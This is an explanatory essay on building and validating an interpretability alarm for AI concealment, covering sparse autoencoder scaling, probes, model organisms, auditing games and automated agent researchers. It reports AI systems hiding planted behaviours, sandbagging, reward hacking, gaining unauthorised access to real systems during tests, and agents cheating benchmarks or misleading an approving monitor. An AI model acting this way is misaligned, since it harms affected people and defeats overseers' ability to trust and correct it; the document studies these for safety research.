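Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept was in the training text, the larger the dictionary had to be to contain a feature for it. Concealment is probably rare in ordinary text, so the team may need a large dictionary.

The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, if batch size and activation vector length stay the same. As Templeton and colleagues increased the compute budget, the lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power law. The best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

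Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their SAEs for GPT-4:

L = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

L is the reconstruction error, scaled so that always guessing the average activation gives 1, and C is the compute as a fraction of GPT-4's training compute. Raising C tenfold, from a millionth to a hundred-thousandth, reduces the error only from 0.27 to 0.24. An error of 0.09 would remain however much compute the team used.

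OpenAI also measured how many tokens it takes to train an SAE with n features until it stops improving. The number grew roughly as n^0.65, so ten times as many features need about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times the compute. The team can spread the additional features over more chips, as OpenAI did by splitting its largest SAE into 512 parts. But with the same batch size, 4.5 times as many tokens also means 4.5 times as many steps, which have to run one after another. OpenAI didn't have enough compute to train its 16-million-feature SAE until it stopped improving.

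### Gradient steps and failed runs

In each training step, the computer takes a batch of activations, calculates which small changes to the SAE's weights would reduce the loss fastest (the gradient), and makes those changes. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order. Larger batches reduce the number of steps. With the 131,072 tokens per batch that OpenAI mostly used, training on 40 billion tokens takes about 305,000 steps. With 4,096, a common size in earlier work, it would take nearly 10 million.

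Beyond some size, larger batches stop helping. A batch gives an estimate of the true gradient, and the variance of the random error in that estimate is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size. While the error is large, increasing B makes each step more useful. Once it is small, a larger batch gives almost the same estimate at a higher cost. The computer can't compensate by taking much longer steps either, because the gradient is accurate only near the current weights. A common approximation for the number of steps is

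S = S_min (1 + B*/B)

where S_min is the number needed with a perfect gradient and B* is the batch size at which the number is twice that.

A measured timing helps to put this into days. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire trained an SAE with about a million features on a small model, Gemma-2-2b, using one H100 GPU. Each step took 0.78 seconds for 4,096 tokens. Suppose that the full job needs 3 billion tokens at that batch size, that B* is 100,000, and that each extra GPU processes another 4,096 tokens per step with no time lost to communication:

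| GPUs | Tokens per step | Steps | Total tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 732,000 | 3 billion | 6.6 days |
| 32 | 131,072 | 51,000 | 6.7 billion | 11 hours |
| 256 | 1,048,576 | 32,000 | 33 billion | 6.9 hours |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 29,000 | Unlimited | 6.3 hours |

The first 31 extra GPUs save more than six days, and the next 224 save about four hours. The value of B* is invented, and a team would have to measure it for its own SAE. Results from Gao and colleagues fit the general pattern. Batch size had little effect on the final error of SAEs trained until they stopped improving, but a large effect on the error they could reach with a fixed amount of compute.

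Communication between chips reduces the real gains. An SAE has only two layers, so the usual method of giving each group of chips a few layers doesn't work, and the chips have little else to compute while they exchange data.

Dictionaries for different layers don't depend on each other, so a team with five times the chips can train five of them in the time it takes to train one.

A failed run can add more time than the steps themselves. Both companies looked for good learning rates (the size of each step) on small SAEs and extrapolated to the large ones. Agents can run many of these small trials at once if they have the chips. But some problems appear only at full size or only after training. chanind-goodfire trained an SAE design that learns a threshold for each feature, with a target of 100 active features per token. The full-precision run ended with 17 and two low-precision runs ended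 with 70 and 86, but the training loss showed no sign of the problem.

The team can run several settings at full size simultaneously, which uses more chips to avoid a possible rerun. But this only protects against problems that someone has thought of. The total time for the readout is roughly

T = A + r(Sτ + c)

where A is the time to collect the activations, r is the number of full training runs that have to follow one another, τ is the time per step, and c is the time to check each result. More chips reduce A and, up to a point, Sτ. More agents reduce c, and good ones can reduce r by noticing early that a run is going wrong.

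### Cheaper training

Two recent results reduce different parts of this time. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, November 2026) tested whether an SAE needs new activations at every step or can reuse a smaller stored set. It compares 96 SAEs trained on Llama-3.1 8B with different dictionary sizes, total numbers of training tokens, and numbers of distinct activations among those tokens. Explained variance rose quickly as the stored set grew, then levelled off. Storing only enough activations to reach that point reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with almost no loss of quality.

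A team that stores an eighth as many activations only has to collect an eighth as many, so a 28-hour collection would take 3.5 hours. Storing fewer activations doesn't reduce the number of gradient steps, because Koriagin and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same.

The saving may also be much smaller for large dictionaries. In the longest runs, an SAE with 16,000 features needed 20 million different activations and one with 128,000 needed 160 million, or about 1,200 per feature in both cases. If that ratio held up to OpenAI's 16 million features, which nobody has tested, the SAE would need about 20 billion different activations, half as many as OpenAI used.

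Reuse carries an additional risk for a rare concept, which may not appear in the data at all. If a concept occurs with probability p per token, the chance that it never occurs in U independent tokens is (1 − p)^U. Suppose concealment occurs once in 10 million tokens. A set of 20 million would contain two cases on average, with a 14% chance of containing none. Reusing the set 64 times adds no new cases. The team can add transcripts in which the model conceals something, but then it needs the testbeds before it can train the dictionary.

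Low-precision arithmetic makes each step faster. For an SAE with 262,144 features, chanind-goodfire stored the weights in 16 bits and the optimizer state (running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every weight) in 8 bits. Training then needed 45% of the memory and ran 1.41 times as fast. The million-feature SAE also needed this method because it wouldn't fit on the GPU at full precision. That run lasted only 200 steps, and chanind-goodfire had measured quality only up to about half a million features.

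The lower precision also caused errors that a standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks didn't detect. On tokens with unusually large activations, such as the one at the start of each text, the reconstruction error was 23 times as high as with full precision. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the errors average out, reduced this to about twice the full-precision error and made each step only 1.6% slower. The problem depended on the size of the activations, not on how unfamiliar the text was, so it might not affect a concealment feature, but a team that looked only at the benchmark wouldn't know whether it did.

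### Methods that need no dictionary

Several other methods can read a model's activations without an SAE, and they need very different amounts of preparation for a new model:

| Method | What the team has to train or calculate | Examples with known answers | Main serial part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Up to millions of feature directions | Not for training | Gradient steps and reruns |
| Probe | One direction per concept | Yes | Obtaining the examples |
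| Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer | No | Very little |
| Activation oracle | A fine-tuned language model | Yes | Gradient steps |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two language models | No | Gradient steps, which include writing text |

**Probes** are the obvious choice for a team that already has labelled examples. On the same 113 tasks, probes on Gemma-2-2b's raw activations had an average AUROC of 0.926. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.) Probes limited to at most five SAE features scored between 0.77 and 0.79. That limit makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the SAEs, but the result still suggests that a team with labelled examples of a concept usually doesn't need a dictionary to detect it. An SAE is more useful for finding things that nobody thought to label.

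**The Jacobian lens** produces a list of words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate the effect of a small change in the activations at layer ℓ on the final layer, and average it over positions and prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The average covers 1,000 prompts, while a large SAE trains on billions of tokens. The calculations for different prompts don't depend on each other, and no gradient steps have to run in sequence, so a team with enough chips can process all the prompts at once.

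The lens has already produced results relevant to concealment. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". But it can only show concepts that correspond to single tokens, at least in its basic form, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the model. It may also miss concealment that the model doesn't represent in a form it could put into words.

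There is some doubt about how widely the lens works. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post about a failed replication, compares it with the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's output step directly to the activations and needs no preparation. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These are small, old models, so the result is weak evidence about a frontier model, but it's a good reason to run the logit lens as a comparison. The J++ lens, an improved version in Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates*, calculates separate matrices for clusters of activations and learns how to combine them. It still gives a single matrix per layer, and it found the intermediate steps in models' reasoning more reliably than the original.

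**Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about activations they receive as input. To make one for a new model, a team typically fine-tunes a copy of that model on questions with known answers. The oracle can then answer questions about concepts outside its training, but someone has to check that its answers are based on the activations rather than plausible guesses.

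**Natural language autoencoders**, which Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, don't need those answers, because they learn by rebuilding activations from their own descriptions. But the describing model has to write text during training, so each training step takes much longer than one for a moderately sized SAE.

For the concealment claim, it makes sense to try a probe and the Jacobian lens as soon as the checkpoint is available, while the SAE trains in the background. If a probe works well enough, the causal experiments can begin before the dictionary is ready, and SAE training is no longer on the critical path. If the team can't produce labelled examples, or if the claim is specifically about an SAE feature, it would need to wait for the SAE.

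### Agents and the supply of chips

Automated researchers need chips to run on, and each can request more for its experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own compute use in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work accounted for about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

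The figure covers one week at one company, and interpretability is only part of safety work. It also doesn't measure effort, since Anthropic noted that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Collecting activations as Goodfire did takes about 480 GPU-hours, which is a small amount for a frontier company but becomes a problem when many agents try to do it at once. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, so demand for experiments could grow much faster than the number of chips.

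Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which implies that ten times the labour with the same chips gives 3.5 times the progress. Goodfire's experience suggests that extra labour can help more than this at first, when there is inefficient code to improve. Once the code is efficient, extra labour adds almost nothing to the speed of this step, because the frontier model still has to process the same text on the same chips.

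How the agents organise their work can matter more than how many there are. If a hundred agents each collected their own 3 billion activations on Goodfire's ten machines, the last one would finish after 25 days. If they shared one stored set, they would all have their data after six hours.

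## Building testbeds with known answers

Once the team has a probe or an SAE feature, it needs to know how often that readout is wrong. The team can't measure this on the new model alone, because nobody knows when that model is concealing something. If the feature stays inactive for a week, the model may have concealed nothing, or the feature may have missed the concealment.

Suppose the team builds 20 models that conceal something and 20 that don't, and the feature raises an alarm on 18 of the first group and 6 of the second. Bayes' rule then gives the meaning of an alarm on a model nobody has labelled:

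odds after the alarm = odds before × P(alarm | conceals) / P(alarm | doesn't conceal)

The fraction here is 0.9/0.3, or 3. If the team thought there was a 10% chance that the new model conceals things, an alarm raises that to 25% and no alarm lowers it to 1.6%. Both probabilities in the fraction come from tests on models with known answers. A team that tests only on concealing models can't calculate the fraction, because it doesn't know how often the alarm goes off on models that aren't concealing anything.

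A feature that catches all 20 concealing models in a testbed could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence level takes 59 models with no misses, and those models have to differ from each other in the ways that matter.

### Kinds of testbed

The testbeds that are quickest to build tend to be the least like a frontier model:

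| Testbed | What the builder knows | What building it takes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic activations | Every feature, and when each is active | A short program | Language and behaviour |
| Network compiled from a program | Every step of the computation | Writing the program | Anything learned in training |
| Network trained on a known task | The task's rules, but not how the network follows them | One training run | Most of what a large model does |
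| Model organism | The planted behaviour, but not how the model produces it | Data, usually two training runs, and checks | The way such behaviour arises by itself |

**Synthetic activations** are lists of numbers that a program generates from planted features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard set. Its main version has 16,384 feature directions, many of them arranged in trees where a feature can be active only if its parent is. The program picks some features, scales each one's direction by a strength and adds the results. An SAE receives only the sums, so researchers can check whether it recovers the directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this a "controlled lower-bound test". An SAE design that fails when the activations really are sums of feature directions is unlikely to work on a language model, but passing is much weaker evidence that it will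 work.

**Small networks** also contain a computation to explain. A compiler can turn a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Researchers can also train a network on a task whose rules they know. Some have tested SAEs on networks trained on Othello and chess, where the position of every piece is known at each move. A suite called Pando trains a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden decision tree.

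**Model organisms** are the only testbeds in the table that can conceal something from a user in ordinary conversation, so testing the concealment claim requires them. But even their builders don't know which internal direction represents the concealment. They can check whether a candidate direction is active at the right times, but not whether it is the correct one.

### Testing the benchmarks themselves

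Tests on synthetic data have shown that some standard scores for SAEs are misleading. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six evaluations from SAEBench, the most widely used suite. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so these evaluations measure SAE quality indirectly. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with planted features and compared three of the indirect scores with how well each SAE had recovered those features. The comparison also included a perfect SAE made from the planted features.

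Chanin recommends against using two of the evaluations. The first, Spurious Correlation Removal, deletes the features associated with an irrelevant attribute and measures how much less a biased classifier relies on that attribute. At its standard setting, it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When it deleted 500 features instead of 10, better SAEs tended to score worse (a rank correlation of −0.64). The second, Targeted Probe Perturbation, had almost no correlation with true quality at its standard setting. When it deleted 50 or more features on a real language model, Gemma-2-2b, its scores fell as training went on.

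The most reliable evaluation was the set of 113 classification tasks that chanind-goodfire used to check low-precision training. When Chanin repeated it on the same SAE with different random seeds, the score varied by only about 0.2%. The evaluation still had trouble separating similar SAEs, and it doesn't test whether the decoder directions are right. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions so that each feature had the wrong one, the score didn't change, because the tasks use only the feature strengths. A team could therefore choose an SAE with excellent scores and then find that steering along its "concealment" direction changes something unrelated.

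Training an SAE on 200 million synthetic samples took 20–30 minutes on one H100 GPU. Training one on Gemma-2-2b took about 3 hours for 300 million tokens and 12 hours for 1.5 billion. Most of the time saved comes from not running a language model, though the synthetic SAEs were also smaller, with 4,096 features instead of 32,768. All 35 synthetic SAEs together took less than 20 GPU-hours, so a team with 35 GPUs could train them in half an hour. Agents are very useful here because they can test a new SAE design or a new score on many artificial datasets before anyone uses it on the frontier model.

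The artificial data needs variety, though. When Chanin changed how often the planted features were active or how much their strengths varied, the correlation between Spurious Correlation Removal and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Synthetic activations also have no words attached, so researchers can't use them to test whether a label such as "concealment" is right.

### Making a model organism

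A varied public set of model organisms comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. It has 56 models, made by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways each. The steps show where the waiting occurs:

| Step | In AuditBench | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the behaviour | 14 short descriptions | A decision about what to test |
| Create the data | 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents per behaviour | The description |
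| Train the behaviour in | One pass through the data | The data and the model's weights |
| Train the model to hide it | A second round of training | The first round |
| Confirm that it is present and hidden | 50 scenarios and 50 attempts to get a confession | The finished model |
| Give it to blind investigators | 16 investigations per model with each set of tools | A model that passed the checks |
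| Score their answers | A language model compares their guesses with the truth | The investigations |

The specification determines what the test can show. Two of the 14 behaviours involve concealment in the sense used here. One model withholds information from users who might harm animals, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Only the first involves possibly harmful requests, so a feature active in both is less likely to be a detector of harmful requests. Deciding which alternatives to rule out takes judgement, and all the later steps depend on that decision.

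**Creating the data** is easy to divide among agents. To train half the models, Sheshadri and colleagues had a version of Claude play an assistant with the behaviour, then mixed 3,000 of the resulting conversations with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on documents describing fictional tests in which the behaviour had appeared. Agents can write thousands of these conversations and documents at the same time, before the new checkpoint exists.

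**Training** can start only after the data is ready. With eight examples per step, one pass takes about 750 gradient steps for the conversations and 5,000 for the documents. Each model's steps run in sequence, but all the models can train at the same time.

After the first round of training, the models often admitted to their behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected confessions, rewrote them to remove the revealing parts, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. A stronger method, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The confessions came from a model that had only been instructed to act as if it had the behaviour, so a team can prepare this data while the first round is running. The second round can't start until the first is finished, because it trains a new set of weights on top of the first.

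**Checking** needs both cases where the behaviour should appear and cases where it should not. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in a model that answers medical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. They measured how often the model gave the biased answer, then removed the patient characteristic from the question and measured again. A model that always recommends a low dose would fail this check. For concealment, the team could pair each question about the secret with a similar but unrelated question. If an organism fails, the team has to change the data or training settings and repeat at least one round.

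With enough chips, making a hundred organisms takes about as long as making the slowest one. Agents therefore save most of the time a small human team would spend building them one after another, but they save much less time on the sequence of steps needed to make each one.

### Auditing games

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a planted behaviour without being told what it is. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, a model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking, and three of four human teams found it. This showed that an audit could succeed, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

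Human games are also hard to repeat. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the games need auditors who are available, and that people who have learned the answer can't play again. A company that improves its tools after each game therefore needs new people every time. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by giving the same model to AI agents, since a fresh copy of an agent doesn't remember the previous game.

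AuditBench uses this approach on a larger scale. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could write up to 25,000 tokens, not counting the output of its tools, before making ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Testing 56 models with 13 sets of tools and 16 repetitions takes 11,648 investigations, which could all run in parallel. At 100 tokens per second, writing 25,000 tokens would take just over four minutes, plus the time the tools take.

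With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool without access to the model's internals raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, then had the target continue them as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations, including SAEs and steering, helped on only one type of model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of internal access |
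|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none; both rates were about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger (KTO) | 3.5 percentage points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger (KTO) | 3.8 percentage points worse |

These are averages over five tools. The worst, steering towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent then followed up. But on a model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation, SAEs raised the success rate from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, though a tool without internal access reached 15 in 16.

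The results are discouraging for interpretability tools, but they partly reflect what the agent did with the evidence. On a model that cheated by hardcoding answers to test cases, the SAE showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and expect it may narrow as agents improve. Results also differ in other games. In a 2025 game about sandbagging, where models deliberately underperform on tests, access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify which models were sandbagging.

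For the concealment alarm, the team can avoid the gap by measuring the feature directly on the organisms' transcripts. The team would also need honest models, which AuditBench doesn't include. All 56 of its models have a planted behaviour, and the agent investigates them on that basis, so the success rates don't show how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

The 56 models contain only 14 behaviours, all planted in the same base model, so they aren't 56 independent tests either. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models, covering six of the behaviours, for developing their tools. The concealment team should make a similar split, because a threshold tuned on an organism will look better than it is when tested on the same organism.

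### The realism problem

A feature that works on concealment that researchers planted in a model may fail on concealment that arose on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a narrow behaviour into a model changes a small, interpretable part of its representations. This may make their models easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour developed gradually during ordinary training.

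*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the choice of training method alone can change which tools seem to work. Wang and colleagues investigated whether the damage that training does to the rest of the model explains this. They retrained 80 organisms from Pando with the same hidden rule but a gentler method, DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The original organisms scored only 86% as well as the base model on a chat benchmark, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the base model's. Retraining repaired much of this damage. The logit lens also tended to become better at revealing the rule in models that regained more of their general ability.

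A damaged organism can therefore make a good tool look bad, or a bad tool look good if narrow training leaves an obvious trace in the activations. Wang and colleagues audited 163 of their own medical organisms and found that the link between a model's quality and how much the Jacobian lens revealed depended on the behaviour. The lens revealed more in race-biased models with better medical accuracy, but less in gender-biased models with better chat quality. These are correlations, and they don't give a team a simple way to correct its results.

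Wang and colleagues do offer a cheap way to reduce the damage, which is to average the organism's weights with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_organism

In one organism with an age bias, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but too weak at 0.6. As q fell, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's. Averaging needs no further training, so agents can try many values of q at once and keep the least damaged organism that still has the behaviour.

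But this only makes the organism more like the model it started from. To find out whether planted concealment looks like natural concealment on the inside, the team needs some natural cases. Reward hacking is so common that the team can compare planted and natural cases straight away, but for rarer behaviour it may have to wait for an incident.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an idea of the wait. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, because its first search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Agents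 can shorten the delay between an incident and its discovery, but they can't find incidents that haven't happened.

After a first incident, a team may be able to produce more like it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, though nobody had planted this behaviour, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If a team can recreate such a situation safely, agents can run it hundreds of times in parallel. However, the model may notice that the copy is a test and behave differently.

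For concealment, the most useful incidents are those where what the model told its user conflicts with the log. They probably exist, since Lindsey mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions. Researchers can compare the log with the model's answer to see what it left out, so they can label the case with some confidence. A dozen such cases would be too few to give a precise miss rate, but if the feature caught 95% of planted concealment in model organisms and only three of the 12 natural cases, the team would know not to rely on the 95% figure.

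### Keeping a library ready

A company can start this work before the new checkpoint arrives by keeping a library of behaviour descriptions, training data, matched controls, scoring code and past incidents, and by testing its methods on older models. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, data and code, and made versions of their organisms from a second base model, Qwen 3 14B. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes reusing the method to rebuild organisms with four of the AuditBench behaviours for a different research project.

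Suppose specifying the behaviours takes 10 days, creating the data takes 2, the two rounds of training and checking take 4, and the blind investigations take 1. Without a library, the testbeds are ready 17 days after the checkpoint arrives. With a library, the first 12 days of work are already done, so the testbeds are ready after 5 days. If training the dictionary takes a week, the testbeds are then off the critical path.

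A library of model organisms is a good way to save construction time, and companies that expect to validate claims repeatedly should probably build one. Once the library's behaviours are public, a new model may have been trained on descriptions of them, and an agent investigating the organisms may recognise them. To maintain the library, companies should keep some behaviours unpublished and add new ones regularly.

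A library helps less with realism. Past incidents show how older models misbehaved, and the company can check whether its planted cases resembled them. But the new model may conceal things for other reasons or represent them differently, and the company may not see a natural example of this until after it has started to rely on the alarm.

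## Running experiments with many agents

With a readout and testbeds ready, the team can start testing the concealment claim. Parallel agents shorten this step more than any other, because many of the experiments don't depend on each other and a program can score most of them.

### The experiment loop

An automated researcher proposes a hypothesis, designs an experiment, runs it, reads the result and revises the hypothesis. For example, to check whether the concealment feature really responds to harmful requests, an agent would write some conversations where the model keeps a harmless secret and others where it openly answers a harmful request. The agent would then compare the feature's strength on the two sets. If the feature is active only when the secret concerns a person, the agent forms a new hypothesis, that the feature tracks personal information, and repeats the process.

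Breadth is the number of hypotheses a team tests at once. Depth is the number of rounds, R, that each need the previous round's result. Calendar time obeys

T ≥ R (t_design + t_run + t_read)

where the three times are those for one round. With b experiments in a round, each lasting ℓ hours and using g GPU-hours, a team with G GPUs has to wait at least

t_run ≥ max(ℓ, b·g/G)

Suppose testing the claim takes 120 experiments in six rounds of 20. One researcher who spends three hours designing each experiment, two hours running it and three hours analysing it will take 120 working days, or 24 weeks. Twenty agents that each spend 15 minutes designing an experiment, two hours running it and 15 minutes analysing it will finish a round in 2.5 hours and all six in 15 hours. Two hundred agents also take 15 hours, because only 20 experiments are ready at a time. If each experiment needs eight GPUs and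 the team has 40, only five experiments can run at once, and the job takes 51 hours with either number of agents.

A wide search also produces false positives. If agents test 1,000 features that have nothing to do with concealment, and each has a 1% chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass. Testing those ten on new cases removes nearly all of them, but it means the search needs at least two rounds, even with unlimited chips.

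### Anthropic's August 2026 study

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how a small team of agents ran this loop for up to two days. The agents were working on training methods rather than interpretability, and looked for ones that reduce a known alignment failure, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in a small open-weight model.

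Four agents first wrote a shared survey of the literature. Then five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the same failure in parallel. In each round, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard of earlier results, ranked a few ideas, and wrote up its favourite as a short paper before seeing any result. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent posted the score and code to a forum that all five could read. Each search ended after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stopped improving.

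The final score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. A method therefore scored zero if it made no improvement on one benchmark, even if it improved all the others. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The winning method was the best of roughly 150 that the agents tried over 48 hours, which works out to about 30 rounds per agent at 1.6 hours each. Training took less than a third of each round, so faster agents and faster scoring could shorten a round considerably. One agent working at the same pace would need ten days to try 150 methods. A team of 150 agents could try them all in 1.6 hours, but each agent would have to choose its method before seeing any results.

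The agents seemed to benefit from seeing results. Scores rose over successive rounds for all ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied. In one search, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap with the forum and 17.1% without it, though this compares only two runs. The agents also tended to settle on similar ideas. In the search for a way to stop models giving in to users, 98% of the methods trained the model on better answers it had generated itself. With more agents, much of the extra work might go into small variations on one idea. Trammell argues that this kind of duplication limits the number of useful researchers.

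#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

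The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing them tested. At the average pace, five agents would have tried about 20 methods in 6.4 hours and used the early scores to choose later methods. The result therefore depends on feedback as well as the quality of the ideas, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

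Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents much either. They did about as well in 30 searches that each began with a human idea as in 30 where they chose their own direction.

#### Noise, cheating and larger models

Taking the best of 150 noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The leading method for each of the ten failures still did better than the untrained model. The methods they selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

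Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some attempts did more than one of these. No cheating attempt became a reported method. The concealment team should expect the same problem if it rewards agents for raising the alarm's detection rate. It could assign other agents to look for cases where the alarm fails.

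The target models in the ten main searches had only 2 to 7 billion parameters. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested just over 50 solutions in around 60 hours, slightly less than one an hour, compared with about three an hour in the small-model searches. The best solution scored 65% on an automated audit, while the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. To keep the rounds short, Chen and colleagues let the agent create training data but not invent training methods.

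They expect the loop to slow further for failures that appear only when a model works on a task for days. The agents also depended on existing benchmarks or automated audits, so they would have had nothing to optimise if nobody knew how to measure a failure.

### Agents doing interpretability

Two projects tested agents on tasks much closer to the concealment claim. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, in which one agent searches for features and another explains them.

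To test an explanation, InterpAgent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that shouldn't. It scores the explanation on seven measures and proposes a revision based on the weakest scores. One feature of a small Gemma-2 model was first labelled as expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The revised explanations correctly described the feature as responding to informal French.

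Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the agent's revised explanations with the label that the same language model had produced in a single attempt:

| Model writing the explanations | Features tested | A revised explanation ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the agent could make up to four revisions and won if any of them ranked above the original. If all five explanations were equally good, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. The French example is better evidence that the loop can correct a label, but it's only one example.

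Most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds, so labelling a feature seems to need few serial steps. A team with enough chips could refine thousands of labels in parallel in the time two short rounds take.

#### Choosing a feature

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the right feature for a given concept. Its 20 tasks covered concepts such as Portuguese text, job postings and clinical symptoms. For each task, an agent wrote test texts, measured which of 131,072 SAE features they activated in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open-weight model, and submitted one feature. Tan and colleagues compared this feature with a reference feature that experts had chosen.

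The overall score is the average of the rank, activation and steering scores. The rank score is based on how prominent the feature is among all features active on the concept, with the expert feature set to 100. The activation score is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), where AUROC measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts. The steering score measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's output when researchers steer with the feature than under the higher-scoring baseline, either no steering or a random direction.

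| Feature chosen by | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

Kimi K3 had the best overall score of the ten agents and GPT-5.6 Luna the worst. The best agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that separate the right texts from the wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.96 compared with 0.99. But none of them got much more than half the experts' steering score.

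The experiment probably exaggerates this weakness. The agents could only measure activations, and they had to submit a feature before anyone tested its effect on the output. Some of the reference features also came from a public collection of features for steering. A real team would let its agents try steering with several candidates, which would add a round but might close part of the gap.

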